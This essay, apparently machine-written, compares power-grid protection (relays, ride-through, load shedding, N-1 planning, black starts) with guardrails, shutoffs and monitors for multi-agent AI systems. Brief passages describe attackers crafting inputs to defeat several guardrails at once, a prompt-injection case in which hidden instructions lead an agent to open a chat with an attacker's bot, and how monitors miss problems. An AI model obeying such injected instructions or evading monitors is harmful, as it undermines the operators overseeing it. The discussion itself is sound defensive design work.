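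Market makers can also leave whenever trading looks too risky, and others may leave for the same reason. An insurance company's assessment agent can't leave unless somebody has given it a shutoff or it refuses the work. On the other hand, exchanges can undo some of the damage afterwards, as they did in 2010 by cancelling thousands of trades at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel an email that an agent has sent, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

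Pausing every participant at once is harder outside a market. An exchange can do it because every order for its contracts passes through its computers. When linked agents belong to different companies, there may be no operator able to halt them all. Power grid operators also have to coordinate with one another, but they at least know which lines and power plants belong to their system.

Even where one company runs every agent, pausing them all helps only with some kinds of load. During the insurance company's hailstorm, 200 claims arrive each hour, so a five-minute pause would leave about 17 more claims waiting and would not reduce the number still to come. Retries are more like the selling in 2010. The agents create that load themselves, so pausing them all at once could interrupt it.

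## Balancing false trips against missed trips, and coordinating settings

One way to keep separate interlocks from spreading a failure is to loosen them by raising their limits or lengthening their delays. The main objection is that a looser interlock may let through the harm it exists to stop. A relay that tolerates more load may fail to detect a distant short circuit, and a guardrail that allows more of the unusual commands it receives will probably allow more destructive ones. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports OpenAI's account of a missed trip on 20 September 2026, when a training run did not stop automatically as expected and staff ended it by hand.

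### Dependability and security

Protection engineers judge a relay by its dependability, which means avoiding missed trips, and its security, which means avoiding false trips. (Security here has nothing to do with attackers.) Neither is enough alone, because a breaker welded shut would never trip falsely and a breaker stuck open would never miss a fault.

Changing a limit to reduce false trips usually causes more missed trips, and vice versa. For example, the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode greatly reduced false trips but let more overreaching actions through.

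Generator owners faced the same choice before the 2003 blackout. A generator that stays connected at an abnormal voltage or frequency can suffer damage that takes months to repair, so owners had reason to make its relays trip early. But each early trip left less generation to support the rest of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also found that many generators' settings were not coordinated with the region's automatic load shedding. If a generator trips at a higher frequency than the one at which load shedding starts, it disconnects before load shedding can help it. The investigators said settings should be tight enough to protect the unit but wide enough to keep it connected for as long as possible.

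This rule gives an engineer a range to work in:

worst disturbance the unit should survive < trip limit < level at which damage begins

If the range is wide, the exact setting matters little. In Spain in 2025, there was almost no room between the permitted operating voltage and the generators' trip limits. Sometimes there is no range at all. Suppose the insurance company's legitimate claims run up to $60,000, but the company cannot afford to lose more than $20,000 on a wrong payment. No payment cap can then allow every legitimate claim and also block every wrong payment over $20,000. The company needs to check something other than size, such as whether the payment matches the repair invoice, or have a person check the larger claims.

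### What the record of relay errors proves

Relays are involved in most large disturbances. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* cites a study of NERC's reports from 1984 to 1988, which found that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of major disturbances. Papic and Vaiman (2016), in *IEEE PES Cascading Failures Working Group (CFWG)*, put the figure at about 70%, but they also count special protection schemes, which are automatic systems that respond to trouble over a wider area.

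Relays respond to disturbances, so they would be involved in most large ones even if they always worked correctly. These figures therefore do not show that relays caused seven in ten blackouts. They also do not separate false trips from missed trips. Papic and Vaiman describe cases in which faulty protection failed to stop a blackout from spreading, and some of those cases may call for more sensitive relays. Both figures also leave out disturbances that relays kept from becoming major.

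More recent records count misoperations, which include failures to operate, late operations and unnecessary ones. The misoperation rate is their share of all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). Rates of about 4% to 6% are typical of the latest regional figures:

- In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).
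- In western North America it was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.
- In the region that MRO oversees, in the middle of the continent, it was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

The 6% rate leaves out the times a relay correctly stays closed during a distant fault, so it is not the share of all relay decisions that are wrong. It is therefore not comparable with the false-trip rates that developers publish for guardrails, which are shares of all harmless actions. Suppose a guardrail checks a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It blocks 830 of the harmful actions and 3,996 (0.4%) of the harmless ones. Developers would report a false-trip rate of 0.4%, although 83%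 of the guardrail's blocks are wrong.

Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation in NERC's records. They were split fairly evenly between trips during a fault and trips without one. Incorrect settings were the leading cause of misoperations overall. This supports checking settings more than it supports loosening them all, since a setting can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Digital relays accounted for more than 58% of misoperations, but this shows they are worse than older types only if they make up a smaller share of the relays in service.

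Misoperations also start about one automatic transmission outage a day in North America, based on figures in NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). Those outages are about 6% of the total but about 9% of the combined severity, which depends on the number and voltage of the lines and transformers lost. The difference may arise partly because a relay often misoperates while another device is clearing a real fault, so the grid loses two pieces of equipment instead of one.

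### Making devices vote

Engineers can also combine several devices. Suppose each device has a 1% chance of tripping when it should not and a 1% chance of missing real trouble, and the devices err independently. If either of two devices can trip the breaker, the chances are:

- false trip: 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%
- missed trip: 0.01² = 0.01%

If both devices must agree, the two figures change places. If any two of three must agree, the chance of each kind of error is:

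3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A two-of-three vote is therefore much better than a single device in both respects. The gain depends on independence. The last two columns of the table assume that half of each device's errors have a cause that affects all the devices at once:

| Arrangement | False trips, independent errors | Missed trips, independent errors | False trips, half shared | Missed trips, half shared |
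|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the devices share half their errors, the two-of-three vote is only twice as good as a single device, instead of more than thirty times as good. If they share all their errors, the vote is no better than a single device.

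Three guardrails built on the same model could come close to this worst case. Guardrails built on different models would probably share fewer errors, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The guardrails may also all lack the same information. In the example of the old code branches, no model could have told from the record whether the user meant the copies on the server. An attacker makes a joint failure more likely by searching for an input that defeats all the guardrails at once.

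A developer therefore has to measure how often guardrails err on the same action, which takes a large test. Even if a two-of-three vote missed none of 10,000 harmful test cases, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 0.03% of them. By comparison, Anthropic's test of missed trips used 52 real actions.

The best arrangement also depends on how common harmful actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose two guardrails with independent errors check a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. Letting either guardrail block an action causes about 19,800 more false trips than requiring both to agree, and prevents about two missed trips. This is worthwhile only if a missed trip does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as a false trip. Wrongly deleting a customer database might do that much harm, but sending a badly worded email would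 not.

A company that makes this calculation for its own agent will usually leave out the trips its interlock causes elsewhere. In the branching process described earlier, a λ of 0.5 doubles the expected number of trips. If all trips cost the same, the more sensitive arrangement is justified only if a missed trip costs at least about 20,000 times as much as a false trip. The right setting for one company may therefore be too sensitive for the system as a whole.

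### Tolerating heavy load

After the 2003 blackout, NERC adopted the standard PRC-023 for relays on high-voltage lines. Under the main one of several ways to comply, a relay must not trip at any current up to 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a period of about four hours. Engineers check this with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current lagging by 30 degrees. The relay must still detect faults.

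By NERC's figures, the Sammis-Star line was carrying 2,850 amperes when it tripped, while 150% of its emergency rating would have been about 3,290. A relay that met the standard would have been less likely to disconnect the line, but it might still have done so, because heavy reactive power flow may have pushed the lag beyond 30 degrees, where the relay's reach is longer.

The standard can conflict with dependability. In NERC's earlier example, one relay had to cover two 60-ohm lines, the first with an emergency limit of 2,000 amperes. If that is the rating the standard uses, the relay must tolerate 3,000. At 85% voltage, this current gives a reading of:

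0.85 × 345,000 / (√3 × 3,000) ≈ 56 ohms

If a relay has a simple circular operating region that stops at 56 ohms for load, it reaches only about 98 ohms for a fault, so it would miss faults on the last third of the second line. Digital relays can avoid this conflict by using the angle as a second reading, which lets them ignore heavy load and still detect distant faults.

The closest equivalent for agents is a limit on volume, such as requests per hour or computing time. To copy the standard, a company would have to measure how much work each agent can sustain for several hours, then set the trip limit well above that. It would also have to test the limit under bad conditions, as engineers do when they assume 85% voltage. For example, the insurer's assessment agent stays well under its limit during a hailstorm if everything else works, but not if the fraud agent is unavailable.

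The fraud supplier could also avoid false trips by checking whether requests repeat, as well as counting them. Its limit of 150 requests an hour is meant to stop runaway programs, which usually repeat the same request, whereas a hailstorm produces requests about different claims. The supplier could allow 300 requests an hour for different claims and keep a low limit for repeated ones.

However, an attacker, unlike a short circuit, could deliberately imitate heavy load by inventing different claim numbers to get the higher limit. The standard also relies on grid operators to relieve an overload before the line is damaged. If nobody is watching a group of agents, the volume limit may be the only protection against overload, and raising it to 150% of what an agent can sustain would be unsafe.

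### Riding through brief disturbances

Ride-through means staying connected through a brief disturbance instead of tripping. Papic and Vaiman list PRC-024, a NERC standard for generators' voltage and frequency relays, among the standards that bear on cascades. It defines a zone in which a relay must not trip, and the required wait is shorter when the voltage falls further:

| Voltage falls below | Relay must wait at least |
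|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 3 seconds |
| 75% | 2 seconds |
| 65% | 0.3 seconds |
| 45% | 0.15 seconds |

Most faults on the transmission grid clear within 0.15 seconds, so a generator that follows the table stays connected through the deep but brief dips they cause. An owner can use a tighter setting if it documents that the equipment could not withstand staying connected that long.

Data centres have had no equivalent rule in most of North America. Utility Dive reports that 1,800 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid after a single transmission fault in February 2025. The American Public Power Association reports that two such losses exceeded 1,000 megawatts that year and many more exceeded 100. Texas RE observed 12 smaller ride-through incidents among large loads in Texas, none of which met the threshold for a formal event report. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has proposed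 voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for large loads.

Such a rule must cover all the equipment a site needs to keep running. A review of cryptocurrency mines in Texas, summarised by Texas RE, recommended better coordination of ride-through in cooling equipment. Computers that survive a voltage dip will soon shut down if their cooling stops. The rule must also cover repeated dips, because the data centres that left the Virginia grid in 2024 had protection that counted them.

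For an agent, ride-through would mean holding its work for a set time before it declares a failure or uses a fallback. Suppose the fraud supplier has raised its limit, so the insurer can send all 200 claims an hour during the hailstorm. The service then drops out five times in one hour, for eight minutes each time. If the triage agent falls back immediately, about 133 claims go for full review, and the assessment agent's load rises to 600 minutes, which trips its 480-minute shutoff. If the triage agent holds claims for up to ten minutes, each interruption ends before any claim needs a full review.

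The insurer would have to know how long interruptions usually last, how many claims it can hold, and whether the fraud service, once back online, can process each batch of held claims. It would also have to check other time limits, because a ten-minute hold is useless if the agent's login expires after five minutes. If an outage lasted hours, the claims would still go to the assessment agent, only slightly later.

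The danger of waiting depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Holding a claim is usually safe, but approving claims without a fraud score until the service returns would give a fraudster an incentive to cause interruptions. The danger also depends on the cause of the disturbance. An agent might reasonably wait ten minutes for a slow reply, but it should stop using the fraud service immediately if it finds evidence that someone has taken it over. PRC-024 similarly allows less time for deeper dips.

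### Letting the nearest device act first

Time grading gives the relay nearest a fault the shortest delay and its backups longer ones. Suppose three relays protect a line from a power station to a town, and a fault occurs beyond the last relay. That relay trips after 0.1 seconds. The middle one waits 0.4 seconds and the one at the power station waits 0.7. The 0.3-second steps leave time for a breaker to open, plus a margin for error. If the last relay works, the other two detect that the current has returned to normal and do not trip, so only the customers beyond the fault lose power. If all three had the same delay, the whole line could go dead.

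Among agents, the equivalent is to give each caller a longer time limit than the component it calls. Suppose each caller in the earlier chain of orchestrator, sub-agent, search tool and database has three attempts and the same 30-second time limit. The orchestrator gives up on its first request just as the search tool's first query expires, then sends a second request while the search tool may still be working on the first.

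To grade the limits, a developer starts at the database and works outwards:

time limit > attempts by the next component × time limit for each attempt

With 10 seconds for each query and a 5-second margin at each step, the limits are:

| Caller | If every caller tries three times | If only the search tool tries three times |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool, for each query | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Sub-agent, for each search | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
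| Orchestrator, for each report | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Longest wait before the orchestrator gives up | 330 seconds | 40 seconds |

Each extra relay on the grid adds a fixed amount to the delay, but when every caller retries, each extra layer roughly triples the wait. Time grading is therefore practical for agents only if few layers retry.

A developer would also have to measure how long each component takes when it is busy, not just its average time. A backup interlock must be able to detect that the one nearer the failure has acted. A relay can detect this from the drop in current, but an agent needs an explicit message giving the location and cause of the failure.

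Grading is dangerous when harm builds up quickly during the delay. Engineers know roughly how long a wire can carry a fault current, so they can keep the backup's delay shorter than that. A hijacked agent could make many tool calls in 110 seconds, and few developers know how much damage it could do in that time.

### When nobody can undo the action

All three practices allow some delay or tolerance because equipment can usually withstand it. But an agent can send a payment or delete the only copy of a file in a single call, and a backup interlock that acts a minute later cannot reverse the action. For such actions, the check has to finish before the action starts. A limit on volume also offers little protection, since the first action may do all the harm.

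OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* instead describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for a verdict. The system can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. Human approval can also fail, as most testers in Anthropic's coding study missed the dangerous command.

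A developer can sometimes make the action reversible instead. The insurer could hold each payment for an hour before releasing it, and a coding agent could move files to temporary storage instead of deleting them. A slower check then has time to catch what the first one missed, so the first can be less sensitive. However, holding payments delays every sound one, and some payments may miss a deadline.

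False trips can also cause irreversible harm. If an interlock stops an agent while it is moving customer records, the agent may already have deleted the old copies without finishing the new ones. The safest design for this job checks the whole move before it begins, then lets it finish unless something serious goes wrong.

### Coordinating settings between companies

Grid companies did not always have to coordinate. Sticht recounts that NERC's rules were voluntary until after the 2003 blackout. Congress ordered an enforceable system in 2005, and FERC approved the first 83 mandatory standards in 2007. NERC's standard PRC-004 requires a company to identify misoperations of its relays and notify other owners. For each cause it finds, the company must either write a plan to correct it and consider whether its relays elsewhere have the same problem, or explain why it will not act.

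A similar record for agents would note which interlock acted, its reading and limit, which other agents were waiting, and whether the trip later proved justified. The last item is needed to calculate a misoperation rate. Reporting to existing AI incident databases is mostly voluntary, and the databases usually lack the internal records needed to find a cause.

Suppliers have reason to keep their limits secret because attackers could exploit them. The risk is greatest for guardrails that judge content, since an attacker who knows the exact rule can word a request to avoid triggering it. Volume and time limits are less sensitive, and customers have more need to know them. If the insurer had known the fraud supplier's limit, it could have asked for a higher one before the storm season or slowed its requests during the storm.

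Disclosing settings once would not be enough, because a later change by one company can make them incompatible. If the search tool's owner raised the number of attempts from three to five, a failed search would take 50 seconds instead of 30. The sub-agent's 35-second limit would then expire before the search tool finished its attempts, even though nobody had changed the sub-agent.

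## Shedding load, isolating failures and restarting

Well-coordinated settings make unnecessary trips rarer, but some disturbances are too large for any setting to contain. Grid operators therefore also have system-wide measures. They disconnect some customers to keep others supplied, keep parts of a broken grid running separately, and restart the rest in a planned order. The blackout of 14 August 2003 tested all these measures, with mixed results.

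### Dropping demand in stages

NERC requires load shedding that responds to falling frequency. Each relay disconnects a block of customers when the frequency drops to a set level. Because frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, relays hundreds of kilometres apart can act in a planned order without exchanging messages.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, grids usually shed load in stages as frequency falls. They shed the first block at about 59.3 hertz and the last just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which relays begin to disconnect generators. Together, the stages must cover at least 25% to 30% of a region's demand.

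A second, optional form of load shedding responds to low voltage in one area. It typically waits several seconds after the voltage falls to about 90% of normal, then disconnects several hundred megawatts. It can act while the whole grid is still connected, whereas under-frequency shedding is designed mainly for a part that has already separated from the rest.

Disconnecting some customers early can stop a power failure from spreading. On 2 July 1996, a cascading power failure that began in Idaho affected 2 million people across the western United States and parts of Canada and Mexico. Similar conditions returned the next day, but when the voltage around Boise began to collapse, an operator disconnected customers by hand and contained the disturbance.

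In the 2003 blackout, most of the load shedding came after the northeast had separated from the rest of the grid. Relays dropped 7,800 megawatts of demand in Ontario and 10,648 in New York, but most of both areas still lost power. Ontario separated from New York at 16:10:50, leaving 2,300 megawatts of its hydroelectric generation on the New York side. Ontario's relays dropped 3,000 megawatts, about 12% of the remaining demand. The frequency kept falling, so a second stage dropped another 4,800. Ontario was also still sending 2,500 megawatts to Michigan and Ohio. About a minute later the frequency had fallen to 56 hertz, and the province shut down.

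In eastern New York, the utility serving New York City dropped more than 40% of its demand within seconds. This was not enough either, because generators were tripping at the same time and rapid voltage changes made the disconnections remove less demand than planned. The Task Force added that power was swinging so violently that even a perfect match between supply and demand might not have stabilised the area.

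Western New York, by contrast, had too much generation, because it had gained Ontario's hydroelectric plants and its relays had also shed demand. The frequency rose to 63.4 hertz and five nuclear units tripped. Shedding more demand is therefore not always safer, since the amount has to match the shortage.

### Pausing low-priority work

Agents have no natural equivalent of grid frequency. The insurance company's payment agent cannot tell from its own work how long the assessment agent's queue is. But a company can create a common signal, particularly where its agents share a budget. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents drawing on a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. No agent has a reason to save credits, so the pool runs out and every agent stalls. If every agent could read the remaining balance, the least important ones could stop when it reached 30%, leaving those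 credits for urgent work.

Such a signal is less robust than frequency, because a program must calculate it and a network must deliver it. Each agent would need a default rule for when the signal disappears. If every agent responded by stopping, a fault in the signal would shut down the whole system.

The workload of human reviewers is another possible signal. Reid and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of decisions each reviewer can sustain. If agents produce more than that, the company should slow them down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. Suppose that after a storm the insurer's reviewer receives 16 claims an hour but can handle only 10. If 7 of the 16 come from low-priority work, pausing that work brings the load down to 9. The company should also track how many planted errors reviewers catch, to detect any reviewer who keeps up by approving everything.

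The same approach could have kept the insurer working through the hailstorm. With the fraud agent suspended, full reviews of 200 claims an hour would take 800 minutes of computing time, and the assessment agent halts at 480. If half the claims concern damage that can wait, such as dented cars, the triage agent could postpone them. The workload would then fall to 400 minutes, and the company would keep paying the 100 most urgent claims an hour instead of none.

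The insurer here postpones claims instead of pausing agents. This matters because many agents both request work and do work for others, so pausing one may remove capacity along with demand. Spain's load shedding in 2025 had a similar flaw, because disconnecting a neighbourhood also disconnected its solar panels.

The insurer also still has to process every claim it postpones, whereas a household that loses its lights for an hour doesn't use twice as much light in the next hour. A company can therefore adapt load shedding to agents, but it has to supply the common signal, rank the work beforehand and plan for the backlog.

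### Islands and direct-current links

An island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest and runs on its own generation. In the 2003 blackout, the largest island inside the affected area was mostly in western New York. It stabilised with about half its earlier demand and kept supplying about 5,700 megawatts, mainly from the hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River. Most of New England also survived as part of an island with eastern Canada. This area had been exporting power to New York, so it had enough generation for its own customers once the connection broke.

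Québec avoided most of the disturbance because it connects to its neighbours through direct-current links. Equipment at each end converts between alternating and direct current and controls how much power crosses, so the two grids don't have to be synchronized. The only part of Québec's demand that lost power was a small part connected to Ontario by ordinary lines. However, direct-current links don't instantly supply extra power when a generator fails.

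Engineers have also planned islands in advance. On 22 December 1982, high winds brought down towers carrying two major lines in the western United States. An automatic scheme should have split the western grid into two planned islands, but its signals arrived late, and the grid broke into four. A backup scheme also failed, because its settings were not designed for such severe power flows. In July 1996 a similar scheme produced the five islands its designers intended. The islands were meant to reduce the number of customers affected and speed up restoration, but 2 million people were still affected.

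Investigators of the 2003 blackout found no way for any region to have protected itself by separating, at its borders or internally, before the power surge arrived. Separation could have caused swings as damaging as the surge, and no event that day could have triggered it in time. The surge began at about 16:10:38, and the northeast had separated from the grid to the south and west by 16:10:45.

Québec's survival is compatible with this finding because its links were in place before the disturbance, so nobody had to detect a cascade and decide within a few seconds where to cut the grid. The New England island had no such barrier and survived because the grid happened to break where generation and demand were close to balance.

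### Boundaries between agents

For agents, too, boundaries are most useful if developers build them before anything goes wrong. Three kinds are available, and they contain different problems.

Narrow permissions limit how much damage one agent can do. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task and checking that authority again before each sensitive action. In one example, a manager lowers a purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

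Handing over work in fixed fields makes errors less likely to spread, but companies must also agree on what the fields mean. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The order passes every format check, but the buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

Neither of these limits the volume of work, so neither would have prevented the insurer's hailstorm failure. A buffer could have prevented it. Suppose the insurer queues claims for the fraud supplier and releases no more than 145 an hour, just under the supplier's limit of 150. During an eight-hour storm, 200 claims arrive each hour and 55 of them join the queue. The backlog reaches 440 claims, but the supplier never suspends the insurer. When arrivals return to 100 an hour, the queue shrinks by 45 an hour and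 clears in about ten hours.

The buffer has the same disadvantage as Québec's links. It holds claims back even when the supplier has capacity to spare, and a claim that arrives at the end of the storm waits about three hours. The insurer could reduce the harm from these delays by sending urgent claims first.

Agents also differ from power lines in that they can form new connections while running. An agent may connect to a new service because a document or another agent tells it to. Zenity Labs, a security company cited by Reid and colleagues, used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and answer an attacker's bot through it. A boundary around agents therefore needs a list of permitted connections, enforced by software outside the model, and must also cover shared files.

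Emergency separation is harder to judge. Investigators rejected it in 2003 partly because there was no time, but a cascade among agents that wait for one another's results might last for hours. The investigators were also concerned that separation could do harm. Agents have no spinning machines to fall out of step, but cutting one off may send its work to others, as the fraud agent's suspension did. An isolated group must also contain everything its work requires. To pay small claims without the supplier, the insurer would need a basic fraud check of its own.

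### Restarting without a second failure

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so they can't restart during a complete blackout. In a black start, operators begin with generators that can start without outside power. They use these to energise a line, start a larger station, and reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the available generation. This is much easier when an island has survived. In 2003, the island in western New York became the base for restoring both New York and Ontario. Even so, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

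Before joining two live areas, operators match their frequencies and voltages and wait until their cycles line up. Connecting them out of step would send a surge through both. In 2003, local generation kept the Albany area supplied until operators could reconnect the area to western New York this way.

A technically sound connection may not last. Three lines near Niagara automatically reconnected Ontario to New York at 16:10:56 but tripped again 14 seconds later, because the shortage in Ontario remained. After the New England island stabilised, much of the equipment that industrial customers had disconnected came back on automatically. The returning demand lowered the voltage again, and operators had to cut 505 megawatts of demand by hand.

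An agent system can also contain components that need one another to start. Suppose the insurer's triage agent sends no work until the assessment agent reports that it is healthy, and the assessment agent reports this only after completing a claim. If both stop, neither can restart. The equivalent of a black-start generator would be something that works without the triage agent, such as a test claim that engineers submit directly to the assessment agent. The engineers also need logins, records and stop controls that do not depend on the agents they are trying to restart.

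Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that a company can return its agents to the last state known to be good. The grid has no close equivalent, because nobody can restore its spinning machines and power flows to their state of five minutes ago. But a checkpoint covers only what the company controls. If an agent has placed an order with another firm, restoring the agent's memory does not cancel the order, and the company must rely on the other firm's cooperation, a contract or the law. A clearance period gives people time to intervene before a transaction becomes final.

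Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can cause new errors if it assumes nothing has changed since then. It may repeat a payment it has already made, or use an old spending limit that its manager has since lowered. Before reconnecting an agent, a company should compare the agent's records with those of the bank and other outside systems, and check its permissions again. These checks are the nearest equivalent to matching frequency and voltage before reconnecting parts of a power grid.

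Clearing the backlog also takes planning, because releasing it all at once can trigger another suspension. Suppose the insurer postponed 100 claims an hour for three hours while the fraud agent was suspended, and the storm then passed. If the insurer sends all 300 postponed claims along with the usual 100 new ones, the supplier receives 400 requests within an hour and suspends the insurer again. If the insurer releases 45 postponed claims an hour, total requests stay at 145 an hour and the backlog clears in just under seven hours.

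Restoring load in stages is one of the grid practices that transfer most directly to AI agents, because load that returns all at once can overload any system with limited capacity. Conventional software has the same problem. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to limit incoming work before EC2's management system could recover.

### Planning to survive any single loss

Grid operators also prepare for failures. Under the N-1 criterion, they must run the grid so that losing any one generator or line, including the most important, would not push the rest past its emergency limits. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive the next one. The Task Force concluded that if companies had followed the existing rules in 2003, the disturbance would not have occurred or would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area.

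Recalculating after each loss is essential. On 10 August 1996, two lightly loaded lines in the northwestern United States sagged into trees. For the next hour, operators didn't know that the grid was no longer secure, because nobody had done new studies. The cascade that followed affected 7.5 million people.

The N-1 rule, which requires a power grid to withstand the loss of any one component, is weakest when one cause removes two. The New York City blackout of 1977 began when lightning disabled two lines that shared a tower. Some operators therefore plan for the loss of two components at once where lines share a structure or supply a large city. Planners would likewise need to prepare for agents that share a model or provider to fail together, counting the provider as a single component.

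At four minutes for each full review, the assessment agent reaches its 480-minute limit at 120 claims an hour, so the insurer can survive the loss of the fraud agent only while fewer than 120 arrive. Under N-1, it should start postponing work or arrange another fraud check at 120 claims an hour, even if every agent is still running normally. If the fraud agent drops out on an ordinary day, a 20% increase in claims would then halt the assessment agent. A 30-minute rule would require the insurer to restore some margin before that happened.

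The calculation works because the insurer knows its fallback rules and each agent's capacity. When agents choose their own response to a failure, engineers have to test what happens. They can do this by causing failures deliberately, which is called fault injection or chaos testing. Reid and colleagues list unavailable sub-agents, delayed replies, corrupted outputs and contradictory tool results among the faults to try. Engineers then measure whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. To look for trip cascades, they should also make guardrails block sound work and shutoffs halt healthy agents.

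This testing takes more repetition than a grid calculation because agents may respond differently to the same fault from one run to the next. Removing each of the insurer's five agents at three levels of demand, with 20 runs for each combination, would take 300 runs. If none of the 20 runs for a combination produced a cascade, engineers could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of one is below about 14%. Testing every pair of agents in the same way would take 600 runs.

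Reid and colleagues also warn of a wide gap between tests and real use. N-1 transfers directly as a goal, but agents adapt to one another and the links between them may change after the test, so a system that passed last month may no longer meet it. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated environment and adding complexity gradually.

### Coordinators, rules and records on the grid

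Someone must have enough information to apply N-1 across company borders. In 2003 about 140 organisations each balanced supply and demand in their own part of North America. Above them, 18 reliability coordinators monitored wider regions and directed the response to emergencies.

A coordinator's usefulness depends on its information and authority. FirstEnergy's coordinator, MISO, covered 37 of these areas and had less authority over its members than PJM had over its own. The Task Force found that MISO did not yet have all the capabilities its role required. It recommended that regulators not approve any new coordinating organisation until that organisation had shown that it had the required capabilities.

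NERC's policies already dealt with the harm that one company's protection can do to others. An operator correcting a problem was not supposed to place an undue burden on neighbouring grids, and had to tell other operators if the condition of its own system was burdening them. But NERC relied on peer pressure to enforce these policies, and was indirectly funded by the companies it oversaw. The Task Force considered mandatory standards with penalties the most important of its 46 recommendations. Enforceable standards followed in 2007, but they cover only the equipment they name, and did not cover the data centres that disconnected from the grid in Virginia.

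Investigators got no useful information about why some 40% of the generators that shut down in the blackout did so, and part of the cascade may never be fully explained. The Task Force recommended compulsory reporting and recorders with synchronised clocks, because investigators struggle to establish which trip came first when clocks disagree. Investigators of a cascade among agents would also need to know why each interlock tripped and in what order.

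### Who can act when agents cross company borders

Reid and colleagues divide agent systems into three tiers by the rules that bind any two interacting agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. The second is a federation, in which several organisations accept common rules or use a platform that sets them. The third consists of open environments, where agents meet through public infrastructure and no authority governs them all. A company can enter a different tier without intending to, for example when customers start sending agents to a service built for people.

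The table rates how well each grid practice could work across a whole system in each tier. A company can still apply most of these practices to its own agents in any tier.

| Grid practice | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged load shedding | With changes | With changes | Not at all |
| Permanent buffers | Directly | Directly | With changes |
| Emergency separation | With changes | With changes | Not at all |
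| Staged restart | Directly | With changes | Not at all |
| N-1 planning | With changes | With changes | Not at all |
| Wide-area coordinator | Directly | With changes | Not at all |

A single organisation can see every queue, change every limit and stop every agent. Its main difficulties are technical, such as creating a common signal and keeping its tests up to date.

In a federation, each company controls only its own agents, but a shared platform can measure total activity and slow or pause all agents. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests, shared incident reports and a common log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature prevents a company from changing its account later, though it does not prove that the account is true. These arrangements could give a platform the information that a reliability coordinator has, but the agreement would also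 need to give it authority to act.

They also recommend hiding the conditions that trigger a platform's circuit breakers, so that agents cannot exploit them. This conflicts with load shedding practice, because generator owners need to know the trip frequencies to coordinate their own relays. If a platform keeps its trigger secret, participants cannot set their agents' shutoffs to act later than the platform's. The platform could disclose the order and timing of its responses while hiding how it detects misuse.

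Most of these practices depend on conditions that open environments lack. Nobody can rank all the work, calculate the worst single loss among unknown agents, or hold back everyone's backlog after a failure. Buffers are the exception, because a company can limit its own connections without anyone's permission. But an agent blocked by a buffer may go elsewhere, so the buffer protects its owner more reliably than it protects the system.

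A failure in an open environment could spread through infrastructure that many companies use, such as a marketplace or a model registry. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator could stop it. Several would have to coordinate to halt or roll back their services, but no standards body has brought them together to plan this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting its service interrupted other companies' business.

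Grid operators had a similar worry about lawsuits, which might have made them hesitate to shed load when speed mattered most. The Task Force therefore asked lawmakers to protect anyone who shed load under approved guidelines. The same protection would make sense for an operator that halted agents, but it depends on approved guidelines, which do not exist for agents in open environments.

Reid and colleagues argue that shared circuit breakers and monitoring will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on the infrastructure. The history of the power grid partly supports this. The industry founded NERC in 1968 in response to the 1965 blackout, but its standards remained voluntary for almost 40 years. The Task Force found that the 2003 blackout shared several causes with earlier blackouts, and that parts of the industry had not adequately acted on the recommendations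 that followed those blackouts.
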